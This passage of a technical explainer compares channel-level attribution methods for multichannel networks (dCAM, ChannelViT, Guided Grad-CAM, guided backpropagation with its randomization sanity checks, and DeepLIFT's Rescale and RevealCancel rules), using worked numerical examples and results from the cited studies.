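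1. Arrange the C channels in C rows, shifting the order by one place each time. With three channels, the rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2).
2. Train a convolutional network whose filters each span a whole row and a short stretch of time. The filters can combine channels, and the feature maps keep the rows separate.
3. Compute CAM for the input being explained, which gives one curve per row. A high value means that this ordering of the channels activated the class, but doesn't identify the channel responsible.
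4. For each channel c and place p, find the row with channel c in place p and record that row's curve.
5. Shuffle the channels, rebuild the rows and repeat without retraining. Boniol and colleagues use 100 random orders and average the recorded curves to get R, with a value for each channel, place and time.
6. At each time t, compute how much R varies as a channel moves between places, and multiply this variance by the average activation μ:

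$$\mathrm{dCAM}_{c,t} = \mathrm{Var}_p\left(R_{c,p,t}\right)\,\mu_t$$

The filter weights belong to fixed places, so moving an important channel should change the activation and moving an irrelevant one shouldn't. For example, suppose channel 1 has average activations of 5, 2 and 2 in the three places, and channel 2 has 3, 3 and 3. The variances are 2 and 0, and multiplying them by the average activation of 3 gives dCAM values of 6 and 0. The variance is necessary because every channel appears once in every row, so all channels have the same mean over places.

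A variance can't be negative, so dCAM doesn't show whether a channel supports or opposes the class. Its values also don't add up to the class score. It can also miss important channels. If a filter gives every position the same weight, reordering the channels changes nothing and the map is blank, even if the model uses every channel.

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on artificial series into which they had inserted patterns, so they knew the correct locations. In the easier task, the classes differed in whether the patterns were present. In the harder one, both classes had patterns but differed in whether these occurred at the same time in two channels. The table compares two versions of ResNet on one family of these series. Map quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.02 with 10 channels and 0.002 with 100.

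| task and number of channels | separate channels: accuracy | separate channels: map quality | dCAM network: accuracy | dCAM network: map quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patterns present, 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| patterns present, 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| patterns simultaneous, 10 | 0.53 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| patterns simultaneous, 100 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.004 |

Keeping the channels fully separate gave much better maps when each channel could be judged alone, but failed when the model had to compare channels. dCAM worked when the model had to compare 10 channels, but with 100 its network classified little better than chance and the map was useless. On 23 real data sets, the dCAM version of ResNet averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary ResNet and 74.7% for the version with separate channels.

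Correct locations are rarely known for real data, so Boniol and colleagues suggest checking how many of the shuffled inputs the network still classifies correctly. A low share usually meant a poor map, though a high share didn't guarantee a good one. Computing time grows faster than linearly with the number of channels.

They also applied dCAM to recordings from 76 sensors on a surgical robot, to explain why a network classified some surgeons as novices. An earlier study using CAM had identified pulling the suture with the left hand as a telling gesture. dCAM highlighted the same gesture and linked it to the angle of the left gripper. A trainer could use this detail, but no independent check confirmed that the network relied on that sensor.

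### Transformers with one token per channel and patch

An ordinary vision transformer converts all the channels of each patch into a single list of numbers called a token, which mixes the channels at the first step. Bao and colleagues' ChannelViT instead makes a separate token for each channel in each patch and adds learned labels for the channel and position. Layers of attention then update each token with information from the others, and an extra summary token collects the information the classifier uses.

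A EuroSAT image divided into 64 patches would have 832 tokens instead of 64. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so 13 times as many tokens means 169 times as many comparisons. On the eight-channel microscope images, Bao and colleagues found that ChannelViT reached 68.09% accuracy and an ordinary vision transformer 56.87% when both were trained on random subsets of channels. Without that sampling, ChannelViT took about 12 hours to train and the ordinary transformer about 3. With it, ChannelViT took about 10 hours. *Isolated Channel Vision Transformers* (2025) also criticizes turning channels into extra tokens because it requires so much computation.

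In ChannelViT, Grad-CAM can treat each embedding dimension of the tokens as a feature map over all channels and patches, so its weighted sum has a separate value for every channel in every patch. The layer must come before the last attention step, because ChannelViT classifies from the summary token alone, so the final patch tokens have zero gradient. As in XCM, averaging the gradients over all tokens can assign importance to channels that later layers ignore.

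Even with correct weights, the values describe tokens rather than the original channels. After the first attention layer, a token labeled near-infrared may also contain information from red. Bao and colleagues instead passed relevance scores back through the attention layers. For one cell, this highlighted the channel showing mitochondria, while an ordinary vision transformer gave only a combined map. They present this as an illustration and don't test whether the highlighted channel drove the prediction.

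*Disentangling Channel Semantics in Vision Transformers via Token Decorrelation and Composition-Aware Modulation* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports how evenly the summary token's similarity to the patch tokens was spread over the channels in ChA-MAEViT, a later model of this type. On a scale from 0% for a single channel to 100% for an even spread, the result was 1.6% on eight-channel microscope images and 6.4% on 18-channel satellite images. A map based on this similarity would make the model appear to rely almost entirely on one or two channels. Yet the model's accuracy on the microscope images fell from about 90% to 68% when it received only some of the channels. One possible explanation is that the dominant channel's tokens had already absorbed information from the others.

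Kim and colleagues attribute the concentration to redundancy between channels. Their results only partly fit this explanation, since the satellite data set had the least redundant channels of the three they tested. The only data set with an even spread, at 98.3%, had three or four channels per image, so the number of channels may matter more. A modified model that discourages overlap between the summary token and other context tokens spread its attention more evenly and was more accurate, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether its channel maps were more faithful.

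### When a workaround is enough

An engineer who wants to know how a sensor failure would affect accuracy can replace that sensor's channel across many inputs and measure the drop. The replacement values should match what the failed sensor would send. A heat map adds no useful information to this test.

Multiplying a heat map by channel weights is reasonable if the model uses the same mix of channels everywhere. You can check this by blanking each channel separately inside two regions that the heat map highlights. With 13 bands, this takes 26 extra forward passes. If near-infrared causes most of the drop in the class score in one region and red causes most of it in the other, a rank-1 map like this product can't describe the model.

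Training a network with separate channels makes sense for a new project that will regularly need channel explanations, provided the network can still learn the channel combinations the task requires. If a model already in use mixes its channels in the first layer, finding out which channel mattered at a particular place requires a position-channel method. One such method blanks each channel in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid, one at a time, but this takes 832 extra passes for a single EuroSAT image. Gradient-based methods produce a finer map with far fewer passes.

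## Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM gives a separate value for every input channel without retraining the network. It adds one backward pass to Grad-CAM, which runs all the way to the input instead of stopping at a late layer. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it to make the heat map more detailed, not to separate channels. Grad-CAM's heat map could locate a tiger cat in a photograph but was too coarse to show that the stripes had mattered. Both the finer detail and the channel values come from guided backpropagation, an older method that assigns a value to every color at every pixel, so the channel values are only as reliable as that method.

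### The rule at each ReLU

Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs, where the signal coming back must be positive as well as the ReLU's forward input. If z is the ReLU's forward input, the rule is:

$$s_{\mathrm{below}} = \begin{cases} s_{\mathrm{above}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } s_{\mathrm{above}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

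Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, describe this as a combination of the plain gradient with DeconvNet, a method that checks only the sign of the signal. The three rules differ as follows:

| forward input | signal from above | plain gradient | DeconvNet | guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
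| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals at each ReLU, so it doesn't return the gradient of the class score. Its map can still contain negative values, because after the last ReLU in the backward pass, the signal goes through the weights of the first convolution, which can be negative.

Guided backpropagation is still used. For example, *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

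### One heat map for all channels

Let M(p) be the enlarged Grad-CAM map at position p, and B(p,c) the guided backpropagation value for input channel c at that position. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies them:

$$G(p,c) = M(p)\,B(p,c)$$

M has no index for the channel. At any position where M is positive, the ratio between two channels c and d is therefore:

$$\frac{G(p,c)}{G(p,d)} = \frac{M(p)\,B(p,c)}{M(p)\,B(p,d)} = \frac{B(p,c)}{B(p,d)}$$

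Grad-CAM doesn't affect this ratio. It also can't change the sign of a channel's value, because M is never negative. M only determines how much weight each position gets.

This still improves on a rank-1 map, because B can have a different mix of channels at each position. Guided Grad-CAM also distinguishes models P and Q, whose Grad-CAM maps were identical. At the pixel that mattered, it gives channels 1 and 2 the values 4 and 0 for P, and 0 and 8 for Q.

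Grad-CAM does affect the channel totals, since it weights the positions before the sum. Suppose guided backpropagation gives these values at two positions:

| | field | lake | total without M | total with M = 5 at the field and 1 at the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-infrared | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| red | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Applying the heat map changes the top-ranked channel from red to near-infrared. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it can highlight a place that the model didn't use, and that error then carries over into the channel ranking.

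The product can also fail to separate two classes that compete for the same pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both. Multiplying by Grad-CAM separated them because the animals were in different places. In crop mapping, wheat and barley are possible labels for the same field, and both heat maps may cover all of it. If B hardly changes with the class, Guided Grad-CAM will show nearly the same mix of bands for both crops, even if near-infrared raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other.

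### A channel that lowers the score

Take a single pixel with near-infrared N = 5 and red R = 2, and a network whose class score is ReLU(N) − ReLU(R). Guided Grad-CAM proceeds as follows:

1. The two feature maps have values of 5 and 2, so the score is 3.
2. The gradients of the score with respect to the feature maps are 1 and −1. Grad-CAM computes ReLU(1·5 − 1·2) = 3.
3. In guided backpropagation, a signal of +1 reaches the near-infrared ReLU and passes through. A signal of −1 reaches the red ReLU and stops there. B is therefore 1 for near-infrared and 0 for red.
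4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 for near-infrared and 0 for red.

Setting red to zero would raise the score from 3 to 5, so red lowered the score by 2. The plain gradient, (1, −1), at least shows the direction of this effect, but in the Guided Grad-CAM result, red looks like a band that the network ignores.

The result also depends on where in the network the subtraction happens. The next table compares three networks on the same pixel, each with a score of 3 and a Grad-CAM value of 3.

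| class score | effect of red on the score | plain gradient (N, R) | Guided Grad-CAM (N, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(N) − ReLU(R) | −2 | (1, −1) | (3, 0) |
| ReLU(N − R) | −2 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| ReLU(N) − ReLU(4 − R) | +2 | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The first two networks compute the same score for any pixel where near-infrared is at least as high as red and neither is negative, but red gets 0 in the first and −3 in the second. The second network does the subtraction inside the first convolution, before the only ReLU, so the negative weight is not set to zero.

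In the third network, red raises the class score by suppressing a feature that lowers it. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient at that feature, so red receives a value of 0. A value of 0 can therefore mean that a channel lowered the score, raised it or had no effect.

If near-infrared and red swap values in the first network, the score becomes −3. Grad-CAM's own ReLU then sets M to 0, so the result is 0 for both channels.

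### No baseline and no common units

Guided Grad-CAM doesn't compare the input with a baseline, so its values don't measure a channel's effect relative to a reference input. They also lack completeness, meaning that they needn't add up to any change in the class score. In the first network above, the values 3 and 0 happen to add up to the score. But if the network doubles near-infrared first, so that the score is ReLU(2N) − ReLU(R) = 8, then M is 8 and B is 2 for near-infrared, and Guided Grad-CAM gives it 16, twice the score. Like the plain gradient, B can be zero for a channel whose effect has leveled off.

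Guided Grad-CAM's values also have no common unit, which makes them a problem for ranking channels. The important channel contributes 4 to the score in both P and Q, but Guided Grad-CAM gives it 4 in P and 8 in Q. B is 2 in Q because the weight on channel 2 is 2. Gradient * Input corrects for this by multiplying that weight by the channel's own value of 2, whereas Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the heat map, which is the same for every channel.

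Changing the units of one channel can therefore change the ranking without changing the model's behavior. Suppose an engineer records P's first channel in units a hundred times smaller, so that its value at the pixel is 400 instead of 4, and divides the weight by 100 to compensate. The feature map, the score and the Grad-CAM map stay the same, but B falls from 1 to 0.01 and the Guided Grad-CAM value falls from 4 to 0.04. Standardizing every channel before training removes this dependence on units, but the values then describe a kind of sensitivity per standard deviation, not a contribution to the score.

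### The parameter-randomization test

The arithmetic above shows that guided backpropagation can give wrong answers, but not how much its maps depend on what a real network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which should change any map that explains what the network learned.

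In its main test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the output layer first, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input. At each stage it recomputed the map and compared it with the original. Another version of the test randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. The paper tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. It also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

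They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation between the two maps, with signs included
- the rank correlation between their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two pictures
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of edges

As a check on the scale, they compared gradient maps with random noise and got values close to 0 on all four measures.

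The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized more of a network's weights, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed in any network or data set they tested. They also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a copy with completely random weights.

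On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed, so it passed only on the other measures. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) also confirmed that a bug in the code behind these results had kept the maps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The published maps therefore understate how much these two methods respond once the randomization reaches those layers.

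The bug didn't cause the failure at later layers, because the guided backpropagation map also stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16 in their own test. This matters for channels because the early layers determine only which features the network builds from near-infrared, while the later layers help determine whether those features count for or against a class.

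The bug may partly explain why Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the Grad-CAM map M, one of its two factors, did. Another likely reason is that M varies smoothly, so most of the fine pattern in the product comes from guided backpropagation. A larger change in M would not have helped compare channels anyway, since M cancels out of the ratio between them.

### Why the map resembles the input

Nie and colleagues explain the result by analyzing a network with random weights. Consider the first convolution at one patch of the image, and write q for the patch's values in all channels. Each filter w is a list of random weights of the same length. The forward ReLU keeps only filters that respond positively to the patch, which are those pointing to the same side as q. Averaging many of them cancels their differences and leaves the direction they share:

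$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w\cdot q>0)\,\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

The factor 1(w·q > 0) is 1 for a filter that responds positively and 0 otherwise, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The average filter is a scaled copy of the patch.

For example, suppose a pixel has near-infrared and red values of 2 and 1, and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, starting from (1, 0). Four of them respond positively: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Their sum is about (2.41, 1), already close to the pixel's ratio of 2 to 1.

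The backward signals determine whether this copy reaches the map. In a random network, about half of them are negative. Plain gradients keep the negative signals, which subtract some of the filters, so the result averages out to noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, so the remaining filters add up and the input reappears. Nie and colleagues prove that the map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class the user chooses. They use an approximation to extend the argument to deeper random networks.

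The derivation has a direct consequence for channels, which the paper doesn't discuss. Every patch covering a pixel contributes that pixel's channel values, all multiplied by the same factor. In a random network with enough filters, the ratio between two channels in B therefore approaches the ratio between their values in the input. A brighter band gets more credit even though the network has learned nothing. With standardized inputs, a below-average value becomes a negative attribution. For one-hot DNA, the map would resemble the sequence.

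More input channels require more filters for an equally close copy, because each filter has more weights to average. But in one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, 256 filters with 147 weights each (7 × 7 × 3) were enough to produce a recognizable copy of a photograph. A 3 × 3 filter over 13 bands has fewer weights, 117.

Trained networks behave somewhat differently because their convolutional filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. When they combined VGG-16's trained convolutional layers with random fully connected layers, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and earlier layers influenced it more than later ones.

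Guided backpropagation contains some information about a trained model's channels. If every filter in the first layer has a weight of zero on a band, the guided backpropagation values for that band will be exactly zero. But an engineer can find this out more easily by reading the weights.

The guided backpropagation map contains little information about the decision. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

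Sixt and colleagues give a related explanation for several other methods with modified backpropagation rules, in which each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. After enough layers, almost any starting signal points in the same direction, and later layers can change only its size. This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights. Sixt and colleagues attribute its failure to the extra ReLU instead, and say their results agree with Nie and colleagues' theory.

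One of their experiments comes close to testing the input channels. They replaced the signal at an upper layer with random numbers, sent it back through the network, and repeated this with different random numbers. At each position, they then measured the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between the two results across the feature maps. It reached at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation and most of the other modified methods, but not for DeepLIFT. If the signals that reach the first convolution on the way back have nearly the same direction whatever the later layers send, those layers can do little to change the ratios between input channels.

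### An objection to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the randomization test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only structure, so a random network's map may highlight it. A trained network's map should also highlight it, because the digit determines the label. The two maps can then be similar even if the method depends heavily on the model. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centered object, may have the same problem.

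They designed tasks in which a trained network needs to use different parts of the image from an untrained one. For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits, and the network had to recognize which digits were incomplete. For the second, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. For the third, they joined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, into each image, but only one of the pictures determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. When an image contained two objects, the trained network's map highlighted the relevant one.

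This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional filters select which patches appear. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. But they show example maps rather than measurements, and they did not test Guided Grad-CAM.

Their tasks also have spatial answers. The network had to use one object and ignore another elsewhere in the picture, so a map could be correct without reliably showing which channels the network used. A channel version could put a different digit in each of two channels and let only one determine the label. Even this might be too easy, because the network could learn first-layer weights near zero for the irrelevant channel, and B would reflect those weights. A harder version would make one class depend on channel 1 and another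 on channel 2, then check whether the map switches channels when the user switches classes.

### Checking the channel values

Recent work supports the theory but treats the randomization test more cautiously. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. The random weights must average zero and favor no direction, but they need not be Gaussian. Their result also covers several other modified backpropagation rules. They interpret the maps as showing the input information that a network uses, rather than a score for each part of the input. On this reading, a bright band may show that its pattern passed through the network, but not how much it contributed to the class.

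*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the test but leaves out SSIM. It cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity can stay misleadingly high because randomization that starts at the top preserves the structure of the input and the scale of the activations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) likewise uses the test only to complement other diagnostics.

A map can fail the randomization test under one measure of similarity and pass under another. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after randomization, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce.

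*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a sanity-check failure. That is fair for the later layers, but calling the method "independent of the model" would be too strong. The criticism doesn't depend entirely on randomization, since the comparison between classes uses the trained weights unchanged and the near-infrared and red example follows from the guided backpropagation rule itself.

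Similarity scores can also mislead about channels. Sixt and colleagues note that users of gradient maps usually sum the absolute values over the channels before displaying them. If the values at a pixel change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the sum is 3 both times and the similarity is perfect, although all the credit has moved to the other channel. A similarity score between such pictures, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether the channel values changed.

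Someone with a Guided Grad-CAM result can test whether its channel values help explain the model's choice of class. Dividing each channel's value at a highlighted position by the sum of the absolute values across channels gives the channels' relative values. The calculation can then be repeated for a competing class, and again after randomizing the model's last few layers. If the relative values hardly change, or if they follow the input's own values, they are poor evidence about why the model chose the class.

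Gradient * Input keeps negative signals. For ReLU(N) − ReLU(R), it gives 5 for near-infrared and −2 for red, which add up to the score of 3. But like B, it can be zero for a band whose effect has leveled off.

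## DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT can credit a channel whose effect on the class score has leveled off, because it compares the input with a baseline instead of relying on the gradient at the input. How it treats channels that work together depends on which of its rules the software applies.

### A channel with no gradient

Suppose a network can detect clouds from either of two bands, and its class score is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The score is 0 when both bands are 0, and it stays at 1 once they add up to 1 or more. If both bands are 1, the ReLU's input is −1 and its gradient is 0, so plain gradients, Gradient * Input and guided backpropagation assign zero importance to both bands. Setting either band alone to 0 doesn't change the score either, because the other band keeps it at 1.

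Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation, and they use the same small network to introduce their method. DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the baseline (which they call the reference) and once on the actual input, and records the difference at every neuron:

| | baseline | input | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
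| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DeepLIFT then works backward from the score. Any change in h changes y by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the first ratio is −1. Across the ReLU, z fell by 2 and h fell by 1, so the ratio is 0.5, although the gradient there is 0. A change in either band affects z the way h affects y, so that ratio is also −1. Multiplying the three ratios gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and each band changed by 1, so each receives 0.5. The two shares add up to the score's rise from 0 to 1.

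Saturation doesn't affect every model. In the original paper's test on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients, which also corrects for saturation, did only about as well as Gradient * Input. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is uncommon on that data set.

### Multipliers and the first two rules

The ratios in this calculation are called multipliers. If C is the contribution of neuron x to the change in a later neuron t, and Δx is the difference between x at the input and x at the baseline, the multiplier is:

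$$m_{xt} = \frac{C_{xt}}{\Delta x}$$

A gradient is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change. Multipliers also combine through layers as gradients do. If x affects an output z through neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, the chain rule for multipliers is:

$$m_{xz} = \sum_j m_{xy_j}\,m_{y_jz}$$

This rule preserves completeness, which the paper calls summation-to-delta. The inputs' contributions to each y_j add up to Δy_j, and the contributions of all the y_j add up to Δz, so the inputs' contributions to z also add up to Δz. One backward pass calculates them all.

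The Linear rule covers convolutions and fully connected layers. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then xᵢ contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is wᵢ. The constant b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and contributes nothing. In the first convolution, each filter has separate weights for every input channel, so the rule gives each channel its own multiplier.

The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as a ReLU. Its multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

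Rescale also avoids a sudden jump in Gradient * Input. For example, suppose a ReLU unit outputs max(0, x - 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the gradient are both 0, so Gradient * Input gives x no credit. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but Gradient * Input gives x a credit of 10.1. DeepLIFT, with a baseline of 0, gives x a credit of 0.1.

These rules fix two of Guided Grad-CAM's problems with channels. Recording a band in units a hundred times smaller makes Δx a hundred times larger and the multiplier a hundred times smaller, so the contribution doesn't change. DeepLIFT also keeps negative signals. In the earlier example with near-infrared at 5 and red at 2, Guided Grad-CAM gave red zero in both networks, ReLU(N) − ReLU(R) and ReLU(N) − ReLU(4 − R). Against a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives red −2 in the first network and +2 in the second.

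In DeepLIFT, the later layers can also affect the ratios between channels, whereas in guided backpropagation the backward signals become nearly parallel. Sixt and colleagues attribute the difference to how DeepLIFT treats linear layers, where negative weights turn positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT's signals became parallel too.

### Channels that work together

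Rescale can be misleading when a model needs two channels at once. Suppose the class score is the smaller of two channels, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2. A network can calculate this as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which gives 5 − 3 = 2.

With a zero baseline, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 1. Channel 1 contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Channel 2 contributes +2 through the ReLU, so DeepLIFT attributes the whole score to it, even though the score would be 0 without channel 1.

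The RevealCancel rule handles this by separating the positive and negative changes that reach a neuron. Here Δx⁺ is 5, from channel 1, and Δx⁻ is −2, from channel 2. If x⁰ is the neuron's input at the baseline and f is its function, the rule defines the positive part of the output change as:

$$\Delta y^{+} = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^{+})-f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^{+}+\Delta x^{-})-f(x^0+\Delta x^{-})\big]$$

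The first bracket is the effect of adding the positive change before the negative one, and the second is its effect when added afterward. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. For the ReLU in this example:

1. Added first, the positive change raises the output from 0 to 5. Added second, it raises it from 0 to 3. The average is 4.
2. Added first, the negative change leaves the output at 0. Added second, it lowers it from 5 to 3. The average is −1.
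3. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so channel 1 receives 5 − 4 = 1 and channel 2 receives 0 + 1 = 1.

These are also the Shapley values, since whichever channel is added second contributes the full 2. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Rescale because channel 2 is always the smaller on the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 2), so the gradient for channel 1 is 0.

| | channel 1 (value 5) | channel 2 (value 2) |
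|---|---|---|
| Gradient * Input | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| fall in score if the channel is set to 0 | 2 | 2 |

The answer (0, 2) is useful for finding which channel limits the score. Channel 2 does, and channel 1 could fall from 5 to 2 without any effect. The answer (1, 1) is better for finding which channels the model relies on, because losing either sensor would reduce the score to 0.

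Rescale is also unstable when the two values are close. Values of 2.1 and 2 give (0, 2), while 2 and 2.1 give (2, 0), so a little sensor noise can move all the credit to the other channel. RevealCancel gives (1, 1) in both cases. Averaging Rescale's results over many inputs may hide the problem, but it will still be visible in a map of a single input.

RevealCancel doesn't always match the Shapley values, because it separates changes by sign, not by channel. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the score is 1. Removing either channel alone would reduce it to 0, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Both changes are positive, so RevealCancel treats them as one change of 4 and divides the credit in proportion to size, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Rescale gives the same result.

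RevealCancel can also give credit to channels that had no effect on the output. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3) is 0 at the baseline and still 0 when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4. Rescale gives both channels 0, but RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1, because channel 1 would have activated the neuron without channel 2. These are also the Shapley values, so they are reasonable if the question is about combinations of channels. But if inputs below the threshold are noise, a network with thousands of such neurons can produce a noisy map. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale in that situation.

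### The simulated DNA experiment

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA, where they knew which parts of each sequence determined the label. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, which are short patterns that proteins bind to, for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

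One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present and whether TAL1 was present. It had two convolutional layers, an average over positions and one fully connected layer. The input was one-hot encoded in four channels, and the baseline at every position was the background frequency of each letter, 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G.

For each test sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the credit each stretch received. A good method should credit TAL1 motifs on the TAL1 task and ignore them on the GATA1 task. It should also give stronger matches more credit. On the task that required both motifs, it should give each motif more credit when the other was present.

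| method | result |
|---|---|
| guided backpropagation × input | credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task, and gave no extra credit when both motifs were present |
| Gradient * Input | overrated some weak matches, and sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
| Integrated Gradients | sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
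| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | found both motifs, but with more noise |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale on convolutions and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer | found both motifs with less noise |

"Missed" here means that a strong match received a total of zero or less. The task requiring both motifs resembles the min example, and the network combines the evidence for the two motifs in the fully connected layer. This would explain why using RevealCancel in that one layer was enough.

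In *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) get this arrangement backward when they write that using RevealCancel on the convolutional layers and Rescale on the fully connected layers reduces noise. They also write that Rescale lacks completeness, which contradicts the chain rule above.

The experiment is good evidence that Rescale and Integrated Gradients can miss a cooperating feature in a trained network. It is weaker evidence for a general ranking of methods, because DeepLIFT's developers designed it and it used a single network and simple sequences. It also provides little evidence about channels, because the test added the credit over all four letters and checked only whether it fell in the right place in the sequence. Absent letters can receive credit too, since where the sequence has an A, the differences from the baseline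 are 0.7 for A, −0.2 for C and G, and −0.3 for T.

### DeepLIFT in genomics since then

DeepLIFT is still common in genomics, usually with several baselines made by shuffling the input sequence. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* uses 20 shuffled sequences to explain a model of where proteins bind to DNA. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses ten and also calculates scores with Integrated Gradients and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and reruns the model.

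The 2024 paper also calculates hypothetical scores, which estimate what each of the four letters would contribute at a given position. DeepLIFT can produce these from the multipliers it has already calculated. For example, suppose a position contains an A, the multipliers there are 2 for A and −1 for C, and the baseline is zero. The A contributes 2, and the hypothetical score for C is −1. The hypothetical scores are only estimates because changing the letter could change the multipliers. In silico mutagenesis measures the effect of each change directly, but it needs three extra forward passes per position, or 600 for a sequence of 200 letters.

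Newer work calls for more systematic tests than the original one. *Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models must move beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* evaluates DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on models that take single-letter genetic variants as input, measuring the variability, precision and recall of the attributions.

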